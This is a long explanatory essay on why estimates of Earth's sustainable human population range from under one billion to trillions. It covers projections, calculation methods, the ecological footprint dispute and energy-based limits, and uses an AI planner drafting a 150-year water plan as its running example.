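# How AI planners should handle disputed estimates of the sustainable human population

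## What the question asks and why the answer matters for planning

The sustainable human population is the number of people Earth could support at a stated standard of living without degrading the soil, water, climate and living things they depend on. Scholars have published estimates of this number, or of something close to it, since the seventeenth century. The estimates have not converged, and they range from under one billion to more than a trillion. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so some estimates imply that the population is already far too large and others that it could grow many times larger.

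The disagreement matters most to people who plan far ahead. Suppose a ministry wants a 150-year plan for its country's water and farmland, covering where to build reservoirs, which soils to protect and which valleys to keep free of housing. It asks an AI planner, an AI system that helps draft, model or compare policies whose effects last for decades, to draft the plan. The ministry also asks what population the plan should treat as sustainable, and the planning model cannot run without that number.

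An invented example shows how much the plan depends on which world figure is used. Suppose the country has 40 million people, and the planner crudely assumes that its sustainable population is the same multiple of its present population as the world's is. A world figure of 4 billion then gives the country about 19 million people, and a figure of 16 billion gives it 77 million. If each person needs 1,000 cubic metres of water a year, including water for crops and industry, the planner must find 19 cubic kilometres a year in the first case and 77 in the second. Neither world figure is unusual, since half of the published estimates lie between them.

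Both numbers are also probably the wrong basis for sizing a reservoir. If 40 million people will live in the country, a water supply for 19 million will leave about half of them short, even if the case for the lower figure is strong.

### Four questions behind one number

The ministry's request runs together several questions that need different evidence.

| Question | Name for the answer | What the answer depends on |
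|---|---|---|
| How many people will there be? | Population projection | Births, deaths and migration |
| How many could Earth keep alive? | Maximum population | Physical limits and technology, at whatever quality of life |
| How many could live at a stated standard without depleting nature? | Sustainable population | Physical limits and technology, plus a choice of living standard and of how much nature to protect |
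| How many would be best? | Optimum population | An ethical standard, applied to what is possible |

People most often confuse a population projection with an estimate of the sustainable population. A projection doesn't show whether the projected number is desirable. The campaign group Population Matters (2024) makes this point in *Reproductive rights and the UN's 2024 population projections*, explaining that the United Nations figures describe possible change and don't set a goal for population size. A projection of ten billion also doesn't show that Earth can support ten billion people. In *How many people can the Earth support?*, Joel Cohen (2016) complains that most demographers overlook this source of uncertainty because they add up future births and deaths without asking whether the planet can support the total.

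The maximum population differs from the sustainable population in how long it can last, as well as in how comfortably people live. A country that pumps groundwater faster than rain refills it can feed a large population for decades but not for 150 years, and there is little warning before the wells fail. The optimum population is a separate question, because agreement on a ceiling would not settle whether a population at that ceiling would be better than a smaller one, and ethical theories differ on that.

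### Carrying capacity, from ships to people

Much of the literature uses an older term, carrying capacity. In ecology it means the number of individuals an environment can support indefinitely. The geographer Nathan Sayre traced the phrase to shipping in the 1840s, where it meant the cargo a vessel could hold. Later in the century ranchers and land managers applied it to pasture, for the number of cattle or sheep a stretch of range could feed without ruin to the grass. Wildlife managers took it over for deer and other game. By the 1950s ecologists had attached it to a symbol in a standard equation of population growth:

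dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of animals, r is their growth rate when there are few of them, and K is the carrying capacity. Growth slows as N approaches K and stops when N equals K. Writers on human population were by then already applying the term "carrying capacity" to the whole planet.

A ship's hold has a fixed capacity, but a pasture's capacity depends partly on what the rancher wants. A rancher who wants fat cattle will keep fewer of them than one who wants as many as can survive. Cohen, who heads a laboratory of populations at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, thinks the idea of carrying capacity fails when applied to people, and calls it "a specious metaphor from wildlife management and animal husbandry". Unlike deer, which eat what grows where they live, humans choose what and how much to consume, what to produce and how to produce it, and each choice changes how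 many people can be sustained.

Cohen uses grain to show that the size of a harvest does not by itself determine how many people it will support. When Cohen wrote, the world grew about 2.5 billion tonnes of cereals a year, enough food energy for 10 to 12 billion people if everyone could afford to buy it. In 2015–16 people ate only 43% of it, while 36% went to animals and 21% to industry and other uses. Hundreds of millions of the world's 7.5 billion people were hungry in those years.

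Consumption varies so widely that population size is a poor guide to demand. The demographer Frank Swiaczny, of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, told the Austrian newspaper Kurier (*Weltbevölkerung*, 2026) that the wealthiest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On these figures, the average person in the wealthiest tenth uses more than twenty-five times as much as the average person in the poorer half.

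Limits still exist, and Cohen gives natural constraints and human choices equal standing in the same essay. The ministry's country cannot irrigate for long with more water than its rain, rivers and desalination plants supply. The objection is to treating K as a constant that a planner could look up. It does not rule out a conditional estimate that is stated with the assumptions and value choices it depends on.

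### How many people there are likely to be

The present population is the most certain figure in this subject. The UN estimates it at about 8.3 billion, as Kurier reported in July 2026. The UN usually revises its projections every two years, so a new edition was due in 2026, but none had replaced the 2024 edition by early December. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report in late October.

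*World Population Prospects 2024*, from the UN Population Division, gives a central projection in which the world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Division puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, with the likely date between the mid-2060s and the end of the century.

The first thirty years of the UN projection are much more secure than the rest, because today's population is young and many future parents are already alive. That momentum accounts for around 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth the UN Population Division expects by 2054. Later figures depend on how many children people not yet born will want, and the UN's projections for that period have changed quickly. A decade before the 2024 edition, its demographers gave only a 30% chance that growth would end this century. Our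 World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still rising. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the projected population peak should be lowered a good deal further. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026, for the first time. Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman that keeps a population level in the long run, about 2.1 where few people die young. Their model puts the peak in 2056, at about 9 billion, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), in *新研究*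 (2026). The UN's peak is some thirty years later and 1.3 billion higher.

The two sides nearly agree about current fertility. The UN's 2024 figure for the world was 2.25 births per woman, and the economists' figure for 2026 is about 2.2 or a little less. Much of the gap between their projections probably comes from what each expects fertility to do next. The UN assumes a slight recovery in countries where women now have fewer than two children on average. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, using data on 236 countries and areas since 1950, found that 219 had their own downward trend and that none of these trends was levelling off. They see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back up. Recent revisions have moved in their direction, but a few revisions are weak evidence about the 2080s, and a planner would do better to use both projections than to pick one.

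A ministry also needs a population projection for its own country, which may differ greatly from the global one. The UN counts 63 countries and areas where the population has already peaked and 126 where it will probably keep growing past 2054.

Another difficulty is that most projections stop in 2100, less than halfway through a plan that runs from 2026 to 2176. Samir KC, in *Humanity after the peak*, calls this a "time-horizon problem" for infrastructure, land use and food systems. KC has extended a widely used set of scenarios to 2300. These are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which climate researchers use to describe possible futures for society. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from KC's institute, IIASA, reports that the population in the central scenario, SSP2, falls by 58% after 2100, to about 4.2 billion in 2300. Across the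 study's four scenarios, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, compared with 1.6 times in 2100.

*Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) reports that an extension of the UN's own statistical method gives a similarly wide range for 2300, from 2 to 26 billion people, with a median of 7.5 billion. The ministry's plan ends well before 2300, so its uncertainty is smaller than these ranges, but there is still no narrow forecast for its later decades.

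### The spread of estimates and the 2023 debate

Estimates of how many people Earth could support vary far more than projections of this century's population. In *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?*, Cohen (2024) plots 65 estimates published between 1679 and 1994. Half are between 4 and 16 billion. Those from the second half of the twentieth century alone range from less than 1 billion to more than 1,000 billion.

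In the talk *Background to the IUSSP Debate*, Cohen (2023) described estimates of the sustainable human population as "more political than scientific", with high estimates serving to persuade people that population growth is no problem and low ones that there are already too many of us. An estimate made for political reasons can still be correct. But the estimates have also spread further apart over three centuries, which is more telling. Measurements of a physical constant usually converge as methods improve, so this divergence suggests that the people making the estimates were not all measuring the same thing.

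That talk was part of an online debate held on 18 October 2023 by the International Union for the Scientific Study of Population, the main international society of demographers. The motion was "The population of humans that can be supported sustainably on the planet at ..." Anastasia Pseiridis and Frank Götmark argued for it, Timothy Guinnane and Jacques Emina argued against it, and the audience voted before and after (IUSSP, 2023). In *Is the sustainable population less than 4B?*, Pseiridis (2023) answered "most probably yes" and began with the scarcity of resources, which current habits of production and consumption make worse.

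Four billion is a little under half the people now alive. A yes answer therefore implies that today's population cannot all live reasonably well, year after year, without depleting what later people will need.

The motion is more careful than most questions about the sustainable population because it mentions both a living standard and durability, but it doesn't specify either. Two voters could agree on every crop yield and river flow and still vote on opposite sides because one has in mind a house, a car and beef several times a week, and the other a flat, a tram pass and lentils. Cohen told the audience that judging 4 billion, or any other number, requires first answering at least eleven other questions, including ones about technology, inequality and the time horizon.

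Cohen writes that human carrying capacity depends so much on subtle assumptions and an unknowable future that it has "questionable scientific content". Cohen would rather ask what people need to do and learn over the next 25 years to improve lives while respecting their obligations to future generations and other species. That is sound advice for much of public policy, but 25 years is a sixth of the period the ministry's plan covers, and a dam or a paved-over valley will limit the choices of people who live long after those 25 years.

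### How a number gets into a plan unnoticed

In the ministry's case, somebody asked for the figure, but more often it comes with a dataset. SSP2 is the usual reference scenario in climate research, so an AI planner that loads a standard dataset to study river flows may also load a population path. The extension of that path to 2300 assumes that fertility everywhere eventually settles at 1.75 children per woman. IIASA also provides variants at 1.50 and 2.00, but a user who accepts the default may never learn of them. Other researchers state the assumption openly. *Long-term population projections* presents its results as answers to a "what if" question about fertility after 2100, and a planner can present them the same way.

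A planner can also confuse a population projection with an estimate of the sustainable population. The UN's projection of 10.3 billion is the best-known figure for future population, and an AI planner might well enter it, or a national share of it, as the sustainable limit. The model would then set the limit equal to expected demand and show no overshoot, whatever the state of the aquifers. The reverse mistake, using a sustainable population estimate as the projection, can lead to a reservoir half the size it should be.

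A briefing can also imply a population limit without giving a number, by calling a region "overpopulated" or a housing programme "within the country's carrying capacity". That limit depends on someone's choices about diet, how much water to leave in the rivers and how many wild species to keep. Human consultants write such phrases too, but an AI planner may produce the model, the comparison of options and the briefing in one run, with no colleague to ask between steps where the limit came from.

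## How the estimates are calculated

A population limit usually comes from one of a few kinds of calculation. In a 1995 book, Cohen sorted the published calculations into six methods. *One Planet, How Many People?* (2012), a discussion paper from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), also puts the number at six or more. The methods range from a single multiplication to computer models of the whole economy, and the elaborate ones have not produced narrower answers than the simple ones.

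### Crowding and growth curves

The simplest method is to divide the world's land into regions, assume how many people a square kilometre of each could hold, multiply by area and add up the results. The oldest known estimate applied a single density to all habitable land. In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated that Holland had about a million people and that the Earth's habitable land was about 13,400 times as large as Holland. At Holland's density, the world could therefore hold 13.4 billion people.

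UNEP points out that extrapolating from a sample region only works if the region has already reached the limit of its environment and the same limits apply everywhere else. Neither was true of Holland. Its towns ate grain imported from the Baltic, which the planet as a whole can't do. Holland hadn't reached its limit either. The two provinces that now carry its name have more than six million people, so the same calculation today would give over 80 billion.

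Another method is to fit a curve to past population counts. The researcher picks an equation, such as the logistic equation, which has a ceiling K, and finds the value of K that best fits the counts. In 1920 the scientists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed did this with United States censuses from 1790 to 1910 and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million people. The country passed that figure in the 1960s and now has more than 340 million.

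Pearl and Reed's curve closely matched past population counts, but it didn't explain why growth slows. Growth slows in much the same way when families choose to have fewer children as when people go hungry, so researchers can't identify the cause from the counts alone. They still use population records to estimate limits, most recently Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*.

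### Food supply divided by individual need

A third method is to assume that one resource, usually food, sets the limit. The German geographer Albrecht Penck wrote it as a formula in the 1920s:

people who can be fed = food supply ÷ food requirement per person

For example, the world cereal harvest is about 2.5 billion tonnes. At roughly 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, it contains about 8.75 quadrillion kilocalories. A person who needs 2,200 kilocalories a day needs 803,000 a year, so the harvest contains enough calories for about 10.9 billion people. This is within the range of 10 to 12 billion that Cohen gives for the same harvest.

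Counting only the 43% of the grain that people ate directly in 2015–16 lowers the answer to 4.7 billion. Neither answer is a true limit, because people also eat potatoes, fruit and fish, and some of the grain fed to animals becomes meat, milk and eggs.

Both numbers in Penck's division depend on human choices. The food supply depends on which crops farmers plant, whether they can borrow money for seed and irrigation, and the trade rules their governments agree on. The requirement per person depends on what people are willing to eat. Goff (2025), in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, describes a 2016 study in which Peters and colleagues treated the 48 contiguous American states as a closed farming system. Using present-day land requirements for each food, they estimated that the land could feed 402 million people on the current American diet and 807 million on a vegetarian diet that includes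 dairy products.

Cohen also objects to the assumption that food limits population, because populations often grow fastest in countries with the least food and slowest in countries with plenty. This is good evidence that food supply does not control growth rates today, but weaker evidence about a much larger future population, which could still run short of food.

Food-based calculations have still had practical uses. After the world food crisis of 1972, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated how many people land could support, to guide food aid, according to *China’s natural carrying capacity*, a 2026 review. Researchers later applied the approach to water, and then began to combine several factors.

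### Several needs at once

One way to combine factors is to convert every need into the same resource, usually land, and add up the amounts. The ecological footprint, for example, expresses human demand on nature as an area of productive land and sea. Gretchen Daily, Anne Ehrlich and Paul Ehrlich instead used energy in a 1994 estimate.

Counting a second need besides food can greatly lower an estimate. In 1967 the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit divided the world's land into bands of ten degrees of latitude and estimated the most food that sunlight could produce in each. Goff reports that the total would feed 1,022 billion people. When de Wit allowed each person 750 square metres for housing and other non-farming uses, the figure dropped to 146 billion. With 1,500 square metres each, it was 79 billion.

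The arithmetic behind the drop is simple:

people = land available ÷ (land for food per person + other land per person)

De Wit's results imply that growing one person's food would take only about 125 square metres. Adding 750 square metres of room per person makes each share of land seven times as large, so the land supports a seventh as many people. The estimate therefore depends far more on the choice of how much room people should have than on the biology of crops. Using land area as the single unit is also a problem for needs that are hard to convert into square metres, such as clean drinking water. The conversion rates also depend on technology, since a block of flats needs less ground per person than a street of bungalows.

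A fifth method keeps the needs separate. It relies on the law of the minimum, which the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised in 1840 for crops: growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest, and more of the others won't help. For people, the researcher applies Penck's division to each resource in turn and takes the lowest result:

people = the smallest of (food supply ÷ food need, water supply ÷ water need, energy supply ÷ energy need, …)

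This lets water set the limit in a desert and land set it on an island. But Goff lists several objections that Cohen raised, and the most serious is that resources affect one another. Suppose the farmland in the ministry's country could feed 60 million people if farmers irrigated all of it, and its rivers could supply the homes and factories of 50 million. Liebig's law gives a limit of 50 million. But irrigation would use water from the same rivers, so the country cannot do both, and the real limit is probably below 50 million.

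Some of the other objections suggest instead that the estimates are too low. People respond to shortages by inventing substitutes, which raises the limit, and a larger population doesn't always need proportionately more of everything. But supplies fluctuate, so a population sized for average rainfall will be too large in a drought. People's needs also differ, so an average requirement can hide groups who go without. A planner can't correct for all this by raising or lowering the estimate by a fixed amount, because some of the errors make it too high and others make it too low.

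### Models of the whole system

System models, the sixth method, try to represent these interactions directly. The modeller writes equations for how each part of the world economy affects the others and then runs them forward, so that this year's pollution can reduce next year's harvest, which can change the death rate. The best-known is World3, which Dennis Meadows and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It links population, food production, industrial production, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources.

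World3 produces paths over time instead of a single maximum. In most of its scenarios, growth ended in collapse. New technology, larger resource stocks or population control could delay the collapse, but only policies that together ended population growth and stabilised material consumption prevented it.

Turner (2008) compared World3 with data for 1970–2000 and found that the data resembled the key features of its business-as-usual scenario. This supports the model, since few forecasts from 1972 have been as accurate. But the collapse in that scenario comes around the middle of the twenty-first century, so the comparison covered only a period when nearly everything was still growing and did not test the equations that produce the collapse.

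More recently, Bystroff and Ustaoglu (2021) combined system modelling with curve fitting in *Footprints to singularity*. They fitted an accelerating growth curve to population data up to 1970, and they attribute the shortfall in growth since then to a decline in carrying capacity as ecosystems degrade. In their best-fitting model, carrying capacity is back at its 1965 level and falling, and population will peak soon or has already peaked. The world has added several hundred million people since they published, so population had not already peaked. The larger problem is that falling birth rates could explain the same shortfall without any change in carrying capacity.

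Discover's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* explains that such models are controversial because they rely on unavoidable assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. Modeling more aspects of the world means guessing more quantities.

### How ranges multiply

Most of these methods multiply and divide their inputs, so modest disagreements about each input can produce enormous disagreement about the result. If five inputs each have a fourfold range, the highest result is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 times the lowest. The following figures are invented, except for the energy content of grain, which is again 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram.

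| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 0.75 billion hectares | 3 billion hectares |
| Yearly yield per hectare | 2 tonnes | 8 tonnes |
| Share of the harvest left after waste and industrial use | 20% | 80% |
| Share that farmers can keep producing without exhausting soil and water | 25% | 100% |
| Crops needed per person per day, including animal feed | 8,800 kcal | 2,200 kcal |
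| **People fed** | **82 million** | **84 billion** |

The low case clearly understates what farms can produce now, since 8.3 billion people are alive. It requires all five inputs to be pessimistic at once. If the inputs varied independently and at random within their ranges, high values would partly cancel low ones, and about nine in ten results would fall within a 20-fold range.

But people who make estimates don't choose inputs at random. Somebody who expects technology to disappoint is likely to enter a low yield, heavy waste and badly damaged soils together, and somebody with the opposite outlook will enter three optimistic values. The errors don't cancel in either case. Two careful researchers can then publish estimates that differ a hundredfold, even if neither used an input the other would call absurd.

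### What two surveys found

In 1994, five authors working independently published estimates ranging from under 3 billion to 44 billion. Cohen included them in the survey of 65 estimates discussed earlier, which appeared in The New York Review of Books in 1998. Many authors had given a low and a high figure. The median of the low figures was 7.7 billion and the median of the high figures was 12 billion. If an author gave only one figure, it counted towards both medians.

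Those medians nearly matched the UN's low and high projections for 2050 at the time, 7.8 and 12.5 billion. Cohen took this as a warning that humanity was entering a range where it might meet limits, but added that a survey of past opinion proves nothing about where the limits are. The population was then under 6 billion and has since passed the lower median.

A second survey, Van den Bergh and Rietveld's *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population* (2004), pooled earlier studies and gave the median, 7.7 billion, as the best single estimate. It also found that population projections for 2050 exceeded several of the pooled limits.

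Accounts of this survey differ. The paper's abstract counts 69 past studies, while Cohen and UNEP refer to 94 limits or estimates. Both numbers are probably right, because one study can contain several estimates. The disagreement over the upper bound matters more. Cohen quotes the paper's sentence putting the bounds "given current technology" at 0.65 billion and 98 billion, but a figure of 9.8 billion also circulates online, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. A planner that used the 9.8 billion figure would wrongly conclude that the survey had ruled out any population above 10 billion.

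The agreement of two surveys on 7.7 billion is weak evidence for that figure. The surveys probably share many of the same studies, and Cohen's 7.7 billion is the median of the low figures only. Both surveys also mix estimates for populations living on bare rations with estimates for populations living in comfort, so the median would shift if more authors had published estimates for one of these living standards.

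### Ceilings set by light and heat

The largest estimates are based only on the limits set by physics and biology. *Humanity's Fundamental Environmental Limits* (Binder, Holdahl and colleagues, 2020) applies Liebig's reasoning to a managed planet of humans and plants, and finds that photosynthesis would limit the population before mineral nutrients such as phosphorus did. It estimates that the planet could support more than 200 billion people with technology already demonstrated, and tens of trillions with ideal technology.

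With 200 billion people, all the world's land, including Antarctica and the Sahara, would be about as densely populated as Bangladesh. Ten trillion would make it more crowded than central Manila. Binder and colleagues warn in their abstract, reproduced in the online encyclopaedia Wikenigma, that the numbers are "neither a desirable nor a natural equilibrium population level". Goff notes that the researchers made no allowance for other species that the ecosystem might need, or for personal space and travel.

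Even a few such allowances lower the ceiling quickly. Franck and colleagues calculated in 2011 that Earth could feed 282 billion people if farmers used land in the most productive way. Protecting the rainforests and the northern forests cut that to 150 billion. In a separate scenario with 1,500 square metres of non-farm land per person, but no livestock or protected forests, they calculated 54 billion. They did not account for limits on fresh water, nutrients or energy.

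Estimates based on heat are higher than those based on food. In 1964 the physicist John Fremlin, partly in fun, calculated how many people the planet could cool if each gave off 100 watts. He got 60 quadrillion, or about 120 people per square metre of the Earth's surface, on a sealed planet with giant heat pumps. This is almost certainly the estimate of 10 to 1,000 quadrillion that Cohen left off the chart of 65. Badescu and Cathcart repeated the calculation in 2006 with stricter temperature limits and got 1.3 quadrillion people without heat pumps.

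Both calculations count only body heat. Goff cites an estimate that the average American lifestyle uses about 11,000 watts, and at that rate Badescu and Cathcart's figure would fall to roughly 12 trillion. The standard of living therefore changes the answer about a hundredfold, even when the planet's temperature is the only limit.

These ceilings don't help the ministry much. The lower of Binder and colleagues' two figures is nearly eight times the 26 billion at the top of Nater's range for 2300, so no plausible population will reach it within the life of the plan. The dispute over whether Earth can sustain 4 billion or 16 billion people is about factors that the ceilings leave out.

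### Cohen's eleven questions

Cohen gives the fullest list of those matters, as a set of questions he thinks an estimate has to answer. He does not separate questions of fact from questions of choice, but most of them are fairly clearly one or the other, or involve both.

| Question | Asks for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What average level of material and cultural well-being? | Choice | Somebody must set the standard for food, housing, health and travel |
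| 2. How will people share it? | Choice | Societies differ in how much inequality they accept |
| 3. Which technologies? | Both | Engineers can test what works, but people decide what to use |
| 4. Which political arrangements and freedoms? | Choice | They reflect what people value and will agree to |
| 5. Which economic arrangements? | Both | Governments choose trade rules and incentives, and economists can measure the effects |
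| 6. Which arrangements for births, deaths, migration, families and cities? | Both | Family size is a choice, while age structure is a fact |
| 7. What physical, chemical and biological environment? | Both | Science can study how ecosystems respond, but not how much wild nature to keep |
| 8. How stable should population size be? | Choice | Some people would accept large swings and others would not |
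| 9. Risk or robustness? | Both | Flood odds are facts, and tolerance for floods is a preference |
| 10. What time horizon? | Choice | No measurement shows how far ahead to care |
| 11. Which values, tastes and fashions? | Choice | People may prefer parks or parking lots |

None of the eleven questions can be answered with facts alone, and the choices they involve have factual consequences. Cohen illustrates this for question 8 with ice ages. If Earth could sustain only 1 billion people during an ice age, humanity could keep its population at 1 billion at all times, or let it rise to 8 billion in warm periods and fall again when the ice returned. The sustainable population is eight times larger under the second policy, although the climate is the same.

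Most published estimates answer only a few of the questions explicitly. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, by the economist Partha Dasgupta and colleagues, answers the first by taking an income of $20,000 a person as an acceptable standard. De Wit answered part of it by setting aside 750 or 1,500 square metres a person. Where an author leaves a question unanswered, the calculation still depends on an answer, often whatever was normal in the year the data cover.

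A single country's plan also has to treat some of the choices in the table as forecasts. The ministry can set its own time horizon and decide how much water to leave in the country's rivers, but it can't decide what the rest of the world will eat. If other countries want more beef, the price of the grain the country imports will rise.

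## The case that humanity already exceeds a sustainable number

People who think the population is already too large accept that Earth can, for now, feed the more than eight billion people alive. But they argue that humanity lives partly by using up soil, groundwater, forests, fish and a stable climate faster than anyone can replace them. Daily, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (1994), in *Optimum Human Population Size*, described this as depleting "a one-time inheritance" of essential resources that have no substitute.

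Such overuse can go unnoticed for decades. Suppose a forest holds 1,000 tonnes of timber and regrows 2% of whatever is standing each year. Villagers cut 34 tonnes a year, 1.7 times the first year's growth. They can take the full 34 tonnes for 44 years, and the timber runs out in the 45th. Their sales records would show no change until then.

Goff objects to one low estimate partly because the world passed it long ago without an obvious ecological catastrophe. The forest example weakens that objection, but researchers need evidence that the stocks are shrinking to show that the world is in the same position as the villagers.

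The broadest evidence is a 2018 study of 140 countries by Managi and Kumar, used in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*. Between 1992 and 2014, produced capital (such as roads and machines) doubled per person, human capital (which includes health and education) rose by about 13% per person, and natural capital fell by nearly 40% per person. Some of that fall reflects population growth, but the total value of natural capital also declined, by about 1.2% a year.

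These figures don't settle the matter, because a family that sells a field to put a daughter through medical school may be better off. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that a world rich in healthy ecosystems could reasonably make such a trade. They think the trade has now gone too far, because factories and skilled workers still need materials from nature and somewhere to put their waste. Someone who expects desalination plants to replace aquifers could see the same figures as a good investment. The total also includes fossil fuels, whose depletion matters less if people stop burning them.

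### What "1.7 Earths" measures

The ecological footprint is the best-known attempt to compare what people take from nature with what nature renews. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel developed it in the early 1990s. It adds up the productive area needed for food, fibre, timber, buildings and roads, and then adds the area of forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Researchers compare the total with the productive area that exists, which they call biocapacity:

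number of Earths = area needed ÷ area available

*Ecological Footprint Accounting* (Lin, Wackernagel and colleagues, 2026) puts the available area at 12.2 billion of the planet's 51 billion hectares. A hectare of rainforest grows far more than a hectare of tundra, so the accounts use global hectares, each with the world's average productivity.

According to Global Footprint Network's *Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Falls on July 30* (2026), humanity now uses the equivalent of 1.73 Earths, or about 21 billion global hectares. The date marks when people have used as much as ecosystems renew in the whole year.

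The ratio compares one year's demand with one year's renewal, so it does not show how much stock is left. The villagers' ratio would also be 1.7 in the first year if their forest were ten times as large and they felled ten times as much. The ratio is also not an estimate of the sustainable population. Dividing 8.3 billion people by 1.73 produces such an estimate, 4.8 billion, but a few changes to the assumptions give very different answers.

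| Assumption | People at one Earth or less |
|---|---|
| Present consumption and technology | 4.8 billion |
| The same, with half the productive area left to other species | 2.4 billion |
| Fossil-fuel emissions halved, nothing else changed | 6.9 billion |
| Fossil-fuel emissions ended, nothing else changed | 12 billion |

The second row follows a proposal by the biologist E. O. Wilson. Lin and colleagues cite it when they explain that using exactly one Earth would leave too little for wildlife. The last row is too optimistic because fossil fuels currently save land. They provide fertiliser, heat homes that would otherwise burn wood, and supply the raw material for the synthetics that make up about 70% of the fibre people use. Some replacements would need fields and forests.

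### How much depends on carbon

The table's last two rows move so far because carbon dioxide from fossil fuels makes up about 61% of the footprint. Without it, humanity would be using roughly two-thirds of an Earth. Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Shoe Fit?*, made this their main criticism. They argued that the whole overshoot comes from converting carbon emissions into an imaginary area of forest, and that the size of this forest depends heavily on one number:

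forest area needed = carbon left after the oceans absorb their share ÷ carbon absorbed per hectare of forest

The accounts they examined, for 2008, used an absorption rate of 0.97 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. Humanity's footprint was 18.2 billion global hectares and biocapacity was 12 billion. Carbon made up about 10 billion of the footprint and everything else 8.2 billion, which left 3.8 billion hectares of biocapacity for carbon. To absorb all the carbon on that area, each hectare would have to absorb about 2.6 times as much.

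Many tree plantations absorb carbon that fast. Blomqvist and colleagues calculated that planting eucalyptus on less than half the area of the United States would bring the footprint down to one Earth, though they said no ecologist would recommend doing so. Someone calculating the footprint could also use the rate for old-growth forest, which often releases about as much carbon as it absorbs. The net absorption rate would then be close to zero, and the footprint would approach infinity.

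Their other criticism, which is just as damaging to the case for overshoot, is that the method can't show a global deficit in cropland, grazing land or built-up land, because it sets the area used roughly equal to the area available or caps it at that level. A field that is losing its topsoil counts the same as a healthy one as long as its harvest holds up. The accounts even showed a surplus of fishing grounds when the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed 87% of fish stocks as fully exploited or overexploited. A planner can therefore learn almost nothing from the 1.73 figure about soil or fisheries, which are central to the argument that people are depleting the natural resources they inherited.

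Rees and Wackernagel (2013), in *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, replied that they use the rate at which the world's forests actually absorb carbon, not the rate plantations might achieve. They added that carbon dioxide would not be building up in the air if forests absorbed 2.6 tonnes per hectare. They agreed that the accounts leave out soil loss and overfishing, but said that consistent global data on these don't exist and that including them would make the overshoot larger.

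They also denied that carbon alone is to blame, since more land would be free to absorb carbon if people needed less of it for food and timber. Lin and colleagues compare this to a household that spends more than it earns, where it makes little sense to say which dollars caused the debt. That is fair as bookkeeping, but a household in debt still looks first at its largest bill. Carbon alone would have needed about 0.8 of an Earth in the 2008 accounts, and slightly more than one in the 2026 figures.

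The footprint's defenders have good reason to describe it as a record of the present. Rees and Wackernagel wrote in *Six misconceptions in Blomqvist et al.'s response* (2013) that the accounts "document what is" and are not "a speculation about what could be". But an estimate of how many people Earth could support is a claim about what could be. An AI planner can use the footprint as evidence that the present way of living won't last, mainly because of carbon dioxide. If the planner uses it to derive a population limit, it has to state which energy sources and forests it assumes.

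The measurement is less uncertain than the choice of forest. Lin and Wackernagel (2026) explain in *Estimating the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026* that new data on how much carbon the oceans absorb moved the date about eight days later, while a year of real growth in overshoot moved it about two days earlier. The revision alone lowered the ratio only from about 1.78 to 1.71, and the year's growth raised it to 1.73. French and Swiss government reviewers reproduced the accounts for their countries to within 3%, which confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions behind it.

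Lin and colleagues think the true overshoot is larger than the published figure. The accounts omit methane, which the researchers estimate would add about 15%, or a quarter of an Earth. The accounts also assume that forests still grow at historical rates, although fires and pests are turning some large forests into sources of carbon. Both points seem right, but they concern the present state of the world, so neither answers the objection about plantations.

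In *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013), Blomqvist and colleagues recommend dropping the conversion into land, counting greenhouse gases in tonnes, and measuring other damage separately, often locally. Unlike a count in tonnes, the footprint shows that carbon storage competes with food for land. But separate measures are better for the ministry's purposes, because its reservoirs depend on rainfall and the depth of the country's water table, and neither can be read from a footprint given as a number of Earths.

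### Two billion people at three kilowatts each

Daily and colleagues used energy instead of land as their measure of damage. Burning fuel directly causes air pollution, acid rain and greenhouse gas emissions, and energy also drives much of the other harm people do to nature. In the early 1990s the world used about 13 terawatts, or 13 trillion watts. Rich countries averaged 7.5 kilowatts per person and poor countries about 1 kilowatt. The calculation itself is one division:

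people = total energy use that nature can tolerate ÷ energy use per person

For the second number, Daily and colleagues took 3 kilowatts per person from a scenario by the energy researcher John Holdren, in which rich countries cut their use and poor countries increase theirs until everyone is equal. Americans would have to come down from nearly 12 kilowatts. Daily and colleagues thought existing efficient technology could achieve this while improving most people's standard of living.

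The first number was harder to justify. Since using 13 terawatts was already doing serious harm, they found it "difficult to visualize" a sustainable population that used more than 9. They then lowered the ceiling to 6 terawatts to allow for unpleasant surprises, such as the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons, once thought harmless, destroy the ozone layer. At 3 kilowatts per person, 6 terawatts supports 2 billion people, and a more cautious ceiling of 4.5 terawatts supports 1.5 billion.

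| Energy ceiling | People at 3 kW each | People at 7.5 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 TW, half of the 9 TW limit | 1.5 billion | 0.6 billion |
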